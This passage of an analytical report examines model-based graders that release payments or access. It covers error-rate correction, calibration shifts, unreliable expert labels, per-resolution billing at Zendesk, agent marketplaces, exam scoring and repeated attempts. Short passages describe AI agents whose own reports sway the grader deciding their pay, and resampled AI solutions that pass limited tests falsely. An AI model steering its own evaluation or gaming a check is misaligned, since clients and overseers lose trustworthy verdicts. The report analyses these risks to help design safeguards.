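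For the marketplace's 1,000 submissions, with 100 good and 100 bad ones in the calibration set, the corrected interval runs from about 39% to 60%. An analyst who ignored the grader's errors would report a much narrower interval, 57% to 63%, which excludes the correct figure of 50%. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates at 21 levels of true quality, 10,000 times each. Their corrected interval contained the true share about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error canceled out.

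About three quarters of the variance in the marketplace example comes from the 200 labels, so grading more submissions would hardly narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues give an example with the same error rates, an observed share of 30% and an unlimited supply of graded submissions. They estimate that an interval less than ten percentage points wide would require about 200 labelled cases. The corrected share in that example is zero, and a share can't be negative, so the interval has no lower half. By the same formula, an observed share of 60% would require more than 600 labels for an interval that narrow.

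Dividing the labels unevenly between good and bad work can narrow the interval at no extra cost. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, and then choosing the remaining labels so that approximately:

*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁ = (1 ÷ *p* − 1) × √((1 − *q*₀) ÷ (1 − *q*₁))

With 200 labels and the marketplace's grader, the rule assigns about 160 labels to bad submissions and 40 to good ones when the observed share is 30%, and about 60 to bad and 140 to good when it is 80%. This split is meant to give the best estimate of the average, so it can leave the false-pass rate uncertain. If 18 of the 60 bad submissions passed, for example, the false-pass rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 43%. An operator who mainly wants to know how often bad work gets paid should label more bad work than the rule suggests.

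The experts could also ignore the grader and label 200 randomly chosen submissions. If half were good, the 95% interval would run from 43% to 57%, which is narrower than the one from the corrected verdicts. Correction saves expert labour only if the grader is accurate enough for the task. Lee and colleagues tested seven model-based graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for correction to beat using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

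A grader that agrees closely with people still needs the correction. In one scenario Arawjo demonstrated, researchers pooled several models as a grader and tested them on separate human labels. The grader was in "substantial agreement" with human raters, yet it produced a difference between conditions that looked highly significant but did not exist. Arawjo also found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

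### When the submissions change

The mix of good and bad work may change after the marketplace has built its calibration set. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for this because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which are measured separately on good and bad work. Lee and colleagues found that the corrected estimate stayed accurate when the true share of good work was 50% in a simulated batch and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set.

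Prediction-powered inference, another common method, can be wrong when the share of good work in the calibration set differs from that in the new batch. In its basic form, it measures the gap between the grader's pass rate and the experts' in the calibration set, then adjusts the grader's pass rate in the new batch by the same amount. Suppose a marketplace's grader passes 60% of a new batch in which 50% of the work is good. If only 25% of the calibration set is good, the same grader would pass 45% of it, which is 20 points too many. Subtracting 20 points from 60% gives an estimate of 40%, which is 10 points too low. When the calibration set does match the new work, the method has an advantage over the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that methods of this type make better use of the expert labels, especially when the grader is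 close to guessing.

Lee and colleagues' result depends on the grader's error rates staying the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows what can happen when they differ between sources of work. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the same biology questions, and two larger models graded the answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, and Fiedler estimated this gap in several ways.

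| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and sharing one calibration made the error much larger. Neither 95% interval for the shared calibration included zero, so a reader would have had no warning. Separate calibrations removed this false confidence but made the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to use, with Mistral Large's running from −63.5 to +52.8. A refined version of prediction-powered inference identified the better model but exaggerated the gap.

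The shared calibration failed because the graders were much worse at judging one model's answers. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies the error from any mismatch between the calibration set and the answers being graded. If an unnoticed change in the grader's errors raises the observed pass share by 3 percentage points, the corrected share rises by 5 points when J is 0.6 and by 30 points when J is 0.1.

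Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each source of work and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. The sources shouldn't share a calibration if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the graders' J values did not clearly differ between them, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and neither gap's confidence interval included zero.

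A grader's error rate can also change when contractors switch to better AI models. Li had three language models grade patches from 35 versions of a coding agent, showing them only the bug report and the patch, and compared their grades with the benchmark's test results. One grader, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the patches that failed the tests, depending on the agent version, with a median of 40%. The graders accepted more of the failed patches from more capable versions, even on the same bug reports.

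Li then compared 20 pairs of related versions, most of them successive releases. The raw verdicts misstated the change in success between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's score with error rates measured on the older one raised this error to 19.5 points. Mistakes in the tests may have caused some good patches to fail, but those mistakes would have to vary greatly between agents to explain a range from 2% to 69%.

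Some operators monitor a grader by running it repeatedly on the same labelled submissions. This detects a change in the grader, such as a model update, but it can't detect a higher error rate on newer submissions. The marketplace would need to label new submissions when its contractors adopt a new AI model. Error rates may also rise once money depends on the verdict, which is another reason to continue audits after launch.

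### Single verdicts and rare errors

The correction adjusts an average over many submissions but can't identify which verdicts are wrong. The marketplace knows that 600 of its 1,000 submissions passed and about 500 are good, but it doesn't know which 150 passes are undeserved or which 50 failed submissions deserved payment. Each passed submission still has a 75% chance of being good, so if the marketplace pays on each verdict, it will still make 150 undeserved payments.

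A corrected average is useful when the decision concerns a whole group, such as whether a supplier's work is good enough overall to renew a contract. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test for such decisions. The test estimates a grader's error rates on a small labelled set and uses them to limit the chance of wrongly certifying an AI system. A certified system can still produce bad work, so certification does not replace checking each submission.

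An operator who relies on single verdicts needs to know how high the grader's false-pass rate could be. Suppose experts label 100 submissions as bad and the grader fails all of them. If its true false-pass rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3%. The upper limit on the false-pass rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3%. When a grader fails every bad submission, dividing 3 by the number of bad submissions approximates this limit.

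| Bad submissions labelled, with no false pass | Highest false-pass rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels, a minimum for estimating averages. As the table shows, 15 bad submissions provide very little information about rare false passes. Even with 100 bad submissions, a single false pass would raise the upper limit on the false-pass rate from 3% to nearly 5%.

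The experts usually have to label many more submissions than the table suggests, because only bad submissions count toward the false-pass rate. If 80% of repairs are good, a random sample needs about 500 labels to include 100 bad repairs, and about 1,500 to include 300. Even a 3% false-pass rate could matter to the marketplace, since it would mean 24 undeserved payments in an open call with 800 bad submissions.

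The table also assumes that the bad submissions are independent. A hundred failed attempts at the same refund repair, or a hundred repairs from one contractor, may all contain the same easily detected mistake, in which case they provide much less evidence than a hundred attempts at different jobs by different people. Because error rates can differ sharply from task to task, as in *VerifierBench*, a calibration set should cover many tasks, even if that leaves only a few submissions per task.

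### Faults in the reference standard

Expert labels contain errors too, and these can badly distort a measured error rate. Suppose a grader makes no mistakes on 1,000 submissions, of which 800 are good, but the experts mislabel 5% of the good work and 5% of the bad. They will label 230 submissions bad, of which 190 are bad and 40 are good. The grader correctly passes those 40, so its measured false-pass rate is 40 out of 230, or 17%. With labels like these, the operator can't confirm a false-pass rate of 1% unless someone rechecks the apparent errors.

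Disagreement between experts gives some idea of how many labels might be wrong. Li reports that two experts who both judged 84 web-agent attempts from the *AgentRewardBench* test set agreed on 89.3% of them. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts judged whether AI answers to 101 tasks met each criterion in a rubric. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59, and the model o4-mini's average agreement with them was 0.60. When a grader agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with each other, a disagreement between the grader and an expert may be the expert's mistake as easily as the grader's.

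Some disagreement reflects a difference of opinion, and more careful labelling will not remove it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, six people used a five-point scale to score how well 400 commit messages, programmers' short notes explaining a change, described the change. All six gave the same score on only 8.5% of the messages, and on nearly half, at least two raters were two or more points apart. If experts are this divided about whether a submission deserves payment, a third expert can settle the label, but the client may instead need to clarify the specification.

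The choice of raters can matter even when each group is consistent. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model-based grader with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable by the usual statistical measure, which therefore did not reveal that the two groups were applying different standards. A reported error rate means little without a description of who supplied the labels.

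Human graders may also secretly use AI. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, that contracting firms had dismissed people working on OpenAI's models for secretly using AI. Such contractors' tasks include rating ChatGPT's answers. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a firm that had employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it catches. Cox does not say how many people were dismissed or whether any of their labels were used to measure a grader's errors.

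Other evidence suggests that the practice is common and difficult to detect. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their experience with crowdworkers. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had noticed answers apparently written by a language model, mostly because of the writing style and unusually fast work. According to instructions that Cox obtained, people who check OpenAI contractors' work must look for similar signs and may not use automated AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. A bare pass or fail has no writing style, so verdicts copied from a model would probably be even harder to notice.

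A grader looks more accurate than it is when experts copy their labels from a model that makes similar mistakes. In the marketplace example, suppose a fifth of the experts' labels came from a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the grader. The grader's measured false-pass rate would be 25% instead of 30%, because some of its false passes would be labeled good. To detect copying, the marketplace could mix in submissions that the grader is known to have misjudged. An expert who relies on a similar model will tend to repeat those mistakes, while one who examines the work should catch at least some of them.

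## What each error costs when a verdict releases money or access

A client who knows a grader's error rates and the base rate of good submissions can work out how likely a passed submission is to be good. How likely it must be to justify releasing a payment depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.

### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a submission is good, given everything the gate's operator knows about it, including the grader's verdict. Let *C1* be the cost of a false pass and *C2* the cost of a false failure. If the operator passes the submission, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C1*, because the submission is bad with probability 1 − *p*. If the operator fails it, the expected cost is *p* × *C2*. Passing is cheaper when:

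(1 − *p*) × *C1* < *p* × *C2*

Adding *p* × *C1* to both sides and dividing by *C1* + *C2* gives the rule:

pass when *p* > *C1* ÷ (*C1* + *C2*)

Suppose passing a bad refund repair costs the shop owner $900, which is the $500 fee plus $400 in double refunds before anyone notices. A good repair would be worth $600 to the owner, so wrongly rejecting one loses $600 but saves the $500 fee, for a net cost of $100. The threshold is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 90%. Costs of $9 and $1 would give the same threshold, since only their ratio matters.

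With the hypothetical grader from the first section, 95% of passes among skilled contractors are deserved, so the owner should pay for them. In the open call, only 54% of passes are deserved, so the owner should not pay on a pass alone. With these costs, a pass from this grader justifies payment only if more than about 65% of all submissions are good.

A grader is useful only when its verdict can change the decision. In the open call, the share of good work is below the 90% threshold both among submissions the grader passes and among those it fails, so the owner would reject everything and could save the expense of grading. If a false pass instead cost $100 and a false failure $900, the threshold would be 10%. Among skilled contractors, 20% of the work the grader fails is good, so the owner would do best to pay for every submission.

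Some model-based graders return a probability instead of a pass or a fail. An operator can compare that probability directly with the threshold only if the grader is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the submissions it gives a probability of 0.9 are good.

### Whose costs count

The contractor receives $500 for a pass whether the repair is good or bad, so they would prefer a threshold of zero. If a guarantee makes the contractor pay $700 in penalties for a bad repair, a false pass leaves them $200 worse off than a correct failure. A false failure still costs them $500, so their preferred threshold rises to 200 ÷ (200 + 500), or about 29%.

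Without the guarantee, the fee cancels out of the two parties' combined gains and losses, because the contractor receives what the owner pays. A false pass costs them $400 together in double refunds, and a false failure costs them the $600 that a good repair would have been worth. Their joint threshold for accepting the work is therefore a 40% chance that the repair is good. An owner who sets the threshold alone will reject some work that the two parties together would be better off accepting.

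None of these thresholds includes losses to anyone else. Suppose a bad repair also exposes customers' card details, and the customers lose $29,000 on average.

| Whose costs count | Cost of a false pass | Cost of a false failure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $900 | $100 | 90% |
| Contractor, without a guarantee | none | $500 | 0% |
| Owner and contractor together | $400 | $600 | 40% |
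| Owner, contractor and customers | $29,400 | $600 | 98% |

When the customers' losses are counted, even a pass in the skilled pool is not enough. If the law makes the owner compensate the customers, the owner bears their loss and so has a reason to be stricter. False failures can also harm outsiders, as when a licensing examination wrongly fails a competent nurse and patients lose the care that nurse would have provided.

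### Paying for resolved conversations

In customer service, a model's verdict can already trigger a charge. Zendesk sells support software with AI agents that answer a business's customers. In August 2024 it began pricing these agents by the "automated resolution", so a business pays for each conversation that counts as resolved.

*Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* (Marshall, 2025), written by a Zendesk vice president, describes two layers of checking. First, fixed rules confirm that the customer made a genuine request and that the AI agent handled it from start to finish. A language model then reads the whole conversation and judges whether the agent solved the problem. Under the current definitions, Zendesk runs this second check after 72 hours without a further message from the customer. The business pays for a conversation that passes, called a "verified resolution",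 but not for one that fails, called a "contained resolution".

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, and the AI agent replies that it has issued one. If the payment system rejected the refund and the customer gave up, a passing grade would be a false pass. The shop would pay Zendesk for a problem that nobody solved, and the customer would still be missing the money. The grading model might well miss the error, because it judges the text of the conversation, where the agent says it issued the refund. If the refund did arrive but the grading model found the exchange inconclusive and failed it, that would be a false failure, and the shop would get Zendesk's useful work for free.

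Zendesk runs the grader and collects a fee for each false pass, but loses one for each false failure. This does not show that the grader is lenient, and Zendesk also has a reason to be strict, because a business that finds many undeserved charges may leave. In a May 2026 press release, Zendesk described the confirmation as independent because a dedicated evaluation model performs it. That model may be separate from the AI agent, but Zendesk supplies both. Zendesk published no error rate for the model in its billing rules or the press release, so a buyer would have to measure one.

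The buyer has little reason to check each charge. According to *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra, vendors charge around $0.99 to $1.50 for an AI resolution, while a human resolution costs roughly $10 to $15. If rereading a conversation takes a fifth as long as handling it, each check costs $2 or $3 and recovers at most $1.50. Checking a sample makes more sense, especially since the fee is often the smallest part of the loss; the customer with the duplicate charge, for example, may be missing $80.

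Zendesk lets administrators trace the usage they pay for to individual tickets and see which category each conversation received and why. Putri (2026), in *Zendesk AI agent resolution rate*, a guide from the competing vendor eesel, reports that Zendesk tells customers who disagree with a category to contact its support team. Complaints about a charge therefore go first to the company that issued it.

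### What "verified" changed

TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* presented payment for verified outcomes as a new model in May 2026. But Zendesk had charged by automated resolution for almost two years, and a language model was already checking conversations. The larger change was to the figures that businesses see. As Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains, the automated resolution rate used to count only verified resolutions. Since 18 May 2026 it has counted contained ones as well:

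old rate = verified ÷ all conversations

new rate = (contained + verified) ÷ all conversations

Putri gives an example with 1,000 conversations, where 200 are verified and 300 contained. A human finished the work in another 400, and the last 100 were small talk or system messages. The old rate is 20% and the new one is 50%, although the AI agent did the same work. The bill still covers only the 200 verified conversations. A manager who reads the new rate as the share of customers whose problems were solved would be counting 300 conversations that the model did not confirm.

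The announcement did end one charge, for automatic replies that businesses set up to go out when the software detects, say, an angry message or a particular kind of request. Under the earlier rules, Zendesk counted such a reply as a resolution if nobody answered it within 72 hours. The listed conditions did not include a check by the model, so a customer's silence was apparently enough to trigger a charge.

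The treatment of silence is also the main difference between Zendesk's definition and that of a smaller competitor, Robylon (2026), which would count a resolution only if the customer has confirmed it. A conversation that ends with "thanks, that worked" would probably count under both definitions. If the customer leaves without replying, Zendesk can still count a verified resolution when the model classifies the problem as solved based on the text. Robylon's approach should charge for fewer customers who gave up, but it would leave the vendor unpaid whenever a satisfied customer doesn't reply.

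Each vendor has a commercial reason to favour its own definition. Marshall, for instance, accuses unnamed competitors of charging for abandoned chats and for sales messages that nobody answered. Whichever vendor they choose, buyers can follow Robylon's advice and compare the number of billed resolutions with satisfaction surveys or the number of tickets that customers reopen. If billed resolutions rise and satisfaction doesn't, the grader may be passing more bad work.

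### When the paid party can influence the verdict

Another advantage of satisfaction surveys is that the AI agent doesn't write them, whereas it writes much of the conversation that Zendesk's model reads. When the agent confidently tells a customer that a refund is on its way, that message therefore counts as evidence that the agent's fee is due. Nothing suggests that Zendesk's agents exploit this, but Lù and colleagues found that graders of web tasks tended to accept an agent's own account of its work.

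*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for paid advice. In its main example, a client wants to move a live computer system to a new platform, and several AI agents submit plans and forecasts. If one call to a language model read the plans, chose a provider, later decided whether the work succeeded and set the payments, a provider's persuasive writing could affect the judgement that determines its own pay.

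Della Penna proposes separating the two uses of a report. The client may use every report to decide whom to hire, but the label that determines a provider's payment must come from evidence outside that provider's own report, such as hidden tests, records of the software running, a later audit or other providers' reports.

In practice the separation may be imperfect, and the analysis gives a limit on how much influence is tolerable. Honest advice remains the best strategy if:

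*γ* > *D* + 2 × *L* × *ε*

Here *γ* is how much more an honest report earns, on average, than the best misleading one when the provider cannot influence its own label. *D* is the most the provider could gain by steering the client's decision, for example towards a plan that brings follow-up work. *L* is the most the payment can change with the label. *ε* is the leakage, the largest change in the label's probabilities that the provider's report can cause. The 2 is there because leakage can lower the expected pay for an honest report by up to *L* × *ε* and raise the expected pay for a misleading one by the same amount.

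Suppose a provider earns $500 for a "success" label and nothing otherwise, so *L* is $500. Suppose also that honesty is worth $60 on average and steering the decision is worth at most $20. The condition becomes 60 > 20 + 1,000 × *ε*, so the leakage must stay below 4%. If a well-written report can raise the chance of a "success" label by ten percentage points, the payment no longer guarantees that honesty pays best.

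Larger payments help only a little. Doubling them doubles *γ* and *L* but leaves *D* at $20, which raises the limit from 4% to 5%. The limit never rises above 6%, however large the payments. A client can pay enough to outweigh a provider's interest in the decision, but larger payments also increase the reward for swaying the grader.

Random checks work better. If the leakage is 6% and the client settles a randomly chosen half of the payments on evidence that the provider cannot influence, the effective leakage falls to 3%, which is low enough in this example. Della Penna also shows that when many labels are possible, testing a grader from outside cannot establish that leakage is small, so the designer has to limit the provider's influence when building the system.

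These results are theoretical. They assume a payment rule that already rewards honesty when nothing leaks, and they do not cover collusion between providers or a grader that is simply inaccurate. Finished work also differs from advice because a grade for a repair has to depend on the repair, but the client can keep the contractor's description of the repair from the grader. A grader that sends two refund requests to the repaired shop and counts the refunds gives the contractor less room to persuade than one that reads a summary of the change.

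### Payments between AI agents

When AI agents hire one another, a model may grade the work and release the money without human review. Most of the evidence on such payments comes from designs and simulations, unlike Zendesk's billing, which charges real businesses. In one such design, the draft standard *ERC-8183*, the evaluator could be a program that gets its verdict from a language model.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more cautious design in which agents would trade in a market separate from real-world financial systems. A person would verify an agent's output before it affected anything outside that market, including through a financial transaction. A mistaken verdict could then move money within the market, but a person would have a chance to stop the error from spreading further.

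*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which buyers grade the work they receive. Its 25 agents, built on five inexpensive language models including GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, posted jobs, bid for one another's jobs and did the work. The 234 tasks included data analysis and document editing. After each delivery, the buying agent examined the work and chose to pay between half and all of the agreed price, without knowing the score the task's benchmark had given the work.

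Liu and colleagues found that buyers paid less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of adequate work (work scoring at least 0.5 out of 1). The buyers could usually recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored between 0 and 0.5, payment was only weakly related to quality (a correlation of 0.16).

A buyer in this market has a conflict of interest opposite to Zendesk's, since it keeps whatever it doesn't pay. Some of the 14% may therefore reflect stinginess rather than honest misjudgement, and the experiment does not separate the two. Instructions to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce the disputes. Reputation may have had more effect, because agents that had paid a larger share of the agreed prices tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), though this doesn't show that paying well made them richer. The guaranteed half payment limited how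 much a contractor could lose from one bad verdict.

### Who may mark an examination

Examinations decide access to courses, jobs and professions, and regulators disagree about how far a machine may make those decisions alone. England's regulator, Ofqual, oversees about 240 awarding organisations, which issue around 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it wrote to all of them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or opaque in ways that make results unfair. The requirement for human judgement would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from one awarding organisation, cites Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes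 marking or the review of marking".

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) confirmed the rule in January. The regulator considers AI promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Ofqual published a revised policy in July 2026, but its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, states that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

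Under the 2024 policy, Ofqual regards an automatic marking system as an ordinary technical system rather than AI if human experts set the marking rules and the system cannot depart from them. In this report's terms, the policy restricts model-based graders more than test-based ones.

Several American states let machines score most essays. In New Jersey, an automated system scored about 90% of student essays in 2025 with no human scorer, according to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. For new tests in 2026, the contractor planned to send about 25% of responses to people, including unusual and borderline ones. The president of the state's largest teachers' union wanted a person to check every failing result. That would make sense if wrongly failing a student does much more harm than wrongly passing one.

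### Essay scores that changed

The scoring systems in these states are trained on essays people have already scored, and New Jersey and Texas officials distinguish theirs from chatbots such as ChatGPT. So although the cases below show how people find and correct mistakes after a grade has been issued, they do not measure how often a current language model errs.

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that Massachusetts corrected about 1,400 of 750,000 essay scores that year. A teacher in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores did not match the essays. One essay had received zero out of seven, and a district official who reread it gave it six. The state blamed a temporary technical fault, and the testing contractor had the affected essays rescored by early August.

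People were already scoring 10% of the essays a second time to check the machine. If the 1,400 faulty scores were spread evenly, about 140 would have been among the 75,000 double-scored essays, or fewer than one in 500. They could easily have gone unnoticed among ordinary differences between human and machine scores. The 1,400 also excludes essays that the system misjudged while working normally.

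Texas began using automated scoring for most written answers in December 2023. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that schools and parents had sent about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for human rescoring by July 2025. Nearly 6,200 of those scores (28%) rose. In Dallas, scores rose on 35% of 5,420 rescored tests and on 85% of about 450 third-grade tests.

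None of these percentages is the machine's error rate. Districts generally choose tests for review when they think the scores will rise, and the state never lowers a score on review, so the percentages leave out scores that were too high. Humans originally scored some of the rescored answers. The 6,200 changes amount to 0.2% of all the tests, but nobody rescored the rest in the same way, so the true share of wrong scores could be much higher.

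A group of districts had sued the state over the scoring, among other complaints, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is a fair point about a single essay. It is less convincing for the Dallas third-graders, because nearly 40% of the scores rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale, and differences in taste seem unlikely to explain so many large increases.

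Fixed rules have also produced wrong scores in Texas. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had received extra credit for short typed answers, such as a word or a number. They accounted for 1.7% of the 1.6 million exams under review. The automated essay system had not scored any of these answers. Subject experts had reviewed responses that did not fit the original rules, and a state official gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" for "first". Fixed-rule marking can therefore give students wrong scores even when it is exempt from the restrictions on AI.

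### Reasons, groups and reversals

Ofqual argues that students must be able to challenge a mark, and that this is harder when the explanation for an AI's mark is unreliable or missing. A model's explanation may even contradict its score, as some did in the exam-grading study by Habibullah and colleagues. A test-based grader can give a more dependable reason for a fail, because it identifies the failed check and a contractor can run that check again. But this works only if the client discloses the tests, which may help the next contractor game them.

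An acceptable average error rate can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Suppose 1,000 competent candidates sit a licensing examination, 200 of them writing in a second language. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of the native speakers (16 people) and 17% of the others (34 people), its overall false-failure rate is 5%. Ofqual cites studies in which AI marking performed differently across demographic groups, but gives no figures. An examining body has to measure error rates separately for each group to find such a difference. A random calibration set of 100 competent candidates would include only about 20 from the smaller group, too few to estimate a 17% error rate with any precision.

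Unequal access to corrections can add to unequal errors. Texas charges $50 for a rescore unless the score rises. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most students come from low-income families, the district paid to send 59 tests for rescoring, and seven students moved from failing English to passing. The principal doubted that parents there would have risked the fee themselves.

A wrong verdict costs less if someone can reverse it. If the shop owner could recover the $500 fee for every bad repair, a false pass would cost $400 instead of $900, and the threshold would fall from 90% to 80%. If the owner caught only half of the bad repairs in time, a false pass would cost $650 on average, and the threshold would be about 87%. Completion under *ERC-8183* is final, so a client who uses it should set a higher threshold or arrange a remedy outside it.

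The harm from an error also depends on how soon it is corrected. Massachusetts corrected its scores before most families saw the full reports. In Texas, rescoring results came weeks after the school year ended, and some students spent that time believing they had failed and might have to take a remedial class. The owner of a live database can withdraw access immediately, but that may be too late to help, because anyone who has already copied the customers' records still has them.

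## Repeated attempts and submitters who adapt to the grader

A calibration set usually contains ordinary submissions from people who did the work once, without knowing how the grader would judge it. When a pass releases $500, submitters have reasons to behave differently, and bad work passes more often than the measured false-pass rate suggests. A contractor may try again after a repair fails, or choose from several drafts the one the grader is most likely to pass. People and AI systems can also learn from past verdicts which work gets paid.

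### The arithmetic of trying again

If each bad attempt has an independent chance *f* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* bad attempts passes is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False-pass rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance at 5% that a bad submission passes at least once in ten attempts, the grader would need a false-pass rate of about 0.5%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 600 labelled bad submissions with no false passes.

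Repeated attempts can come from different people. If fifty contractors each send one bad repair for the same job, a grader with a 5% false-pass rate will probably pass at least one. A limit of one attempt per contractor doesn't prevent this. A client who pays for the first repair that passes should therefore count attempts per job.

Retries also make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose the hypothetical refund grader, which passes 95% of good work and 20% of bad, allows three attempts, and no contractor improves between them. Among the skilled contractors, the precision of a pass falls from 95% to 89%, just below the shop owner's 90% threshold. In the open call, it falls from 54% to 34%. Most contractors who fail the first time submitted bad work, so a pass on a later attempt is less likely to be deserved. In the open call, this is true of 640 of the 650 who fail the first time, and only 7% of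 the passes on the second attempt are deserved.

### Resubmitting the same work

The formula applies to different pieces of work, or to a grader whose errors vary at random between runs. If the grader's errors are fixed for a given piece of work, as they nearly always are with tests, resubmitting it unchanged won't change the grade. Three graders can all have a false-pass rate of 5% on first submissions and still differ greatly in how often they wrongly pass work after repeated attempts.

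| How the grader treats bad work | Passes at least once in ten submissions of the same work |
|---|---|
| The same 5% of bad submissions always pass | 5% |
| 10% of bad submissions pass on half of all runs, and the rest never pass | 10% |
| Every bad submission has a 5% chance on every run | 40% |

Model-based graders seem closest to the second row. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two older OpenAI models repeatedly on 29 comparisons, using a setting that allows a lot of randomness. The models changed about 14% of their verdicts on average. On many comparisons they never changed their verdict, while on others they came close to a coin flip.

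A model-based grader's verdicts can vary between runs even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four models ten times each on the same comparisons at that setting. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdicts varied at all. A grader that passes or fails single submissions may behave differently from one that compares answers. An operator can check by running the grader several times on each submission in the calibration set.

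Repeated runs can raise or lower the chance that bad work gets paid, depending on who chooses among the results. Suppose a bad repair passes on 30% of runs. A contractor who may submit it three times and needs only one pass gets paid 66% of the time. If the operator instead runs the grader three times on one submission and requires two passes, the contractor gets paid 22% of the time. The operator can also save the first verdict on each file and return it if the same file is resubmitted. That rule only catches exact copies, so it doesn't replace a limit on attempts.

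### How many attempts to allow

A strict limit on attempts harms good contractors whom the grader wrongly fails. With one attempt, the refund grader leaves 40 of the 800 good contractors in the skilled pool unpaid. With three attempts and independent errors, it leaves almost none unpaid. But retries do little to help good work pass when the grader repeats the same error each time, as with a faulty test.

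Retries are useful when people improve between attempts. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* cites an earlier analysis of a British examination for general practitioners, in which candidates improved on their second and third attempts but not on their fourth and fifth, although there was little data on those later attempts. The paper compares a candidate who eventually passes by luck to a player who must roll a six to start a game and keeps rolling until one comes up. If candidates have stopped improving, further attempts mainly give those who aren't competent more chances to pass this way.

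Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, list ways examining bodies have tried to control this: averaging a candidate's scores, counting only the latest one, or raising the pass mark for later attempts. A higher pass mark for repeat candidates may be open to legal challenge because it holds people to different standards for the same licence. Using a mathematical model, Bertola finds in *Retake opportunities, pass probabilities and preparation for exams* that extra retakes generally reduce preparation, and that students who can study more after a failure do best to try early without much work.

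AI systems can produce new attempts very cheaply. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write many solutions to short programming problems, kept the first that passed a limited set of tests, and checked the passing solutions with a much larger set. Weaker models produced a higher share of false passes, and for many of them no number of retries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Problems that took many attempts tended to be harder, and false passes were more common on hard problems. Even when attempts cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If a wrong solution did more harm than a right one did good, it was sometimes best not to use the weak model at all.

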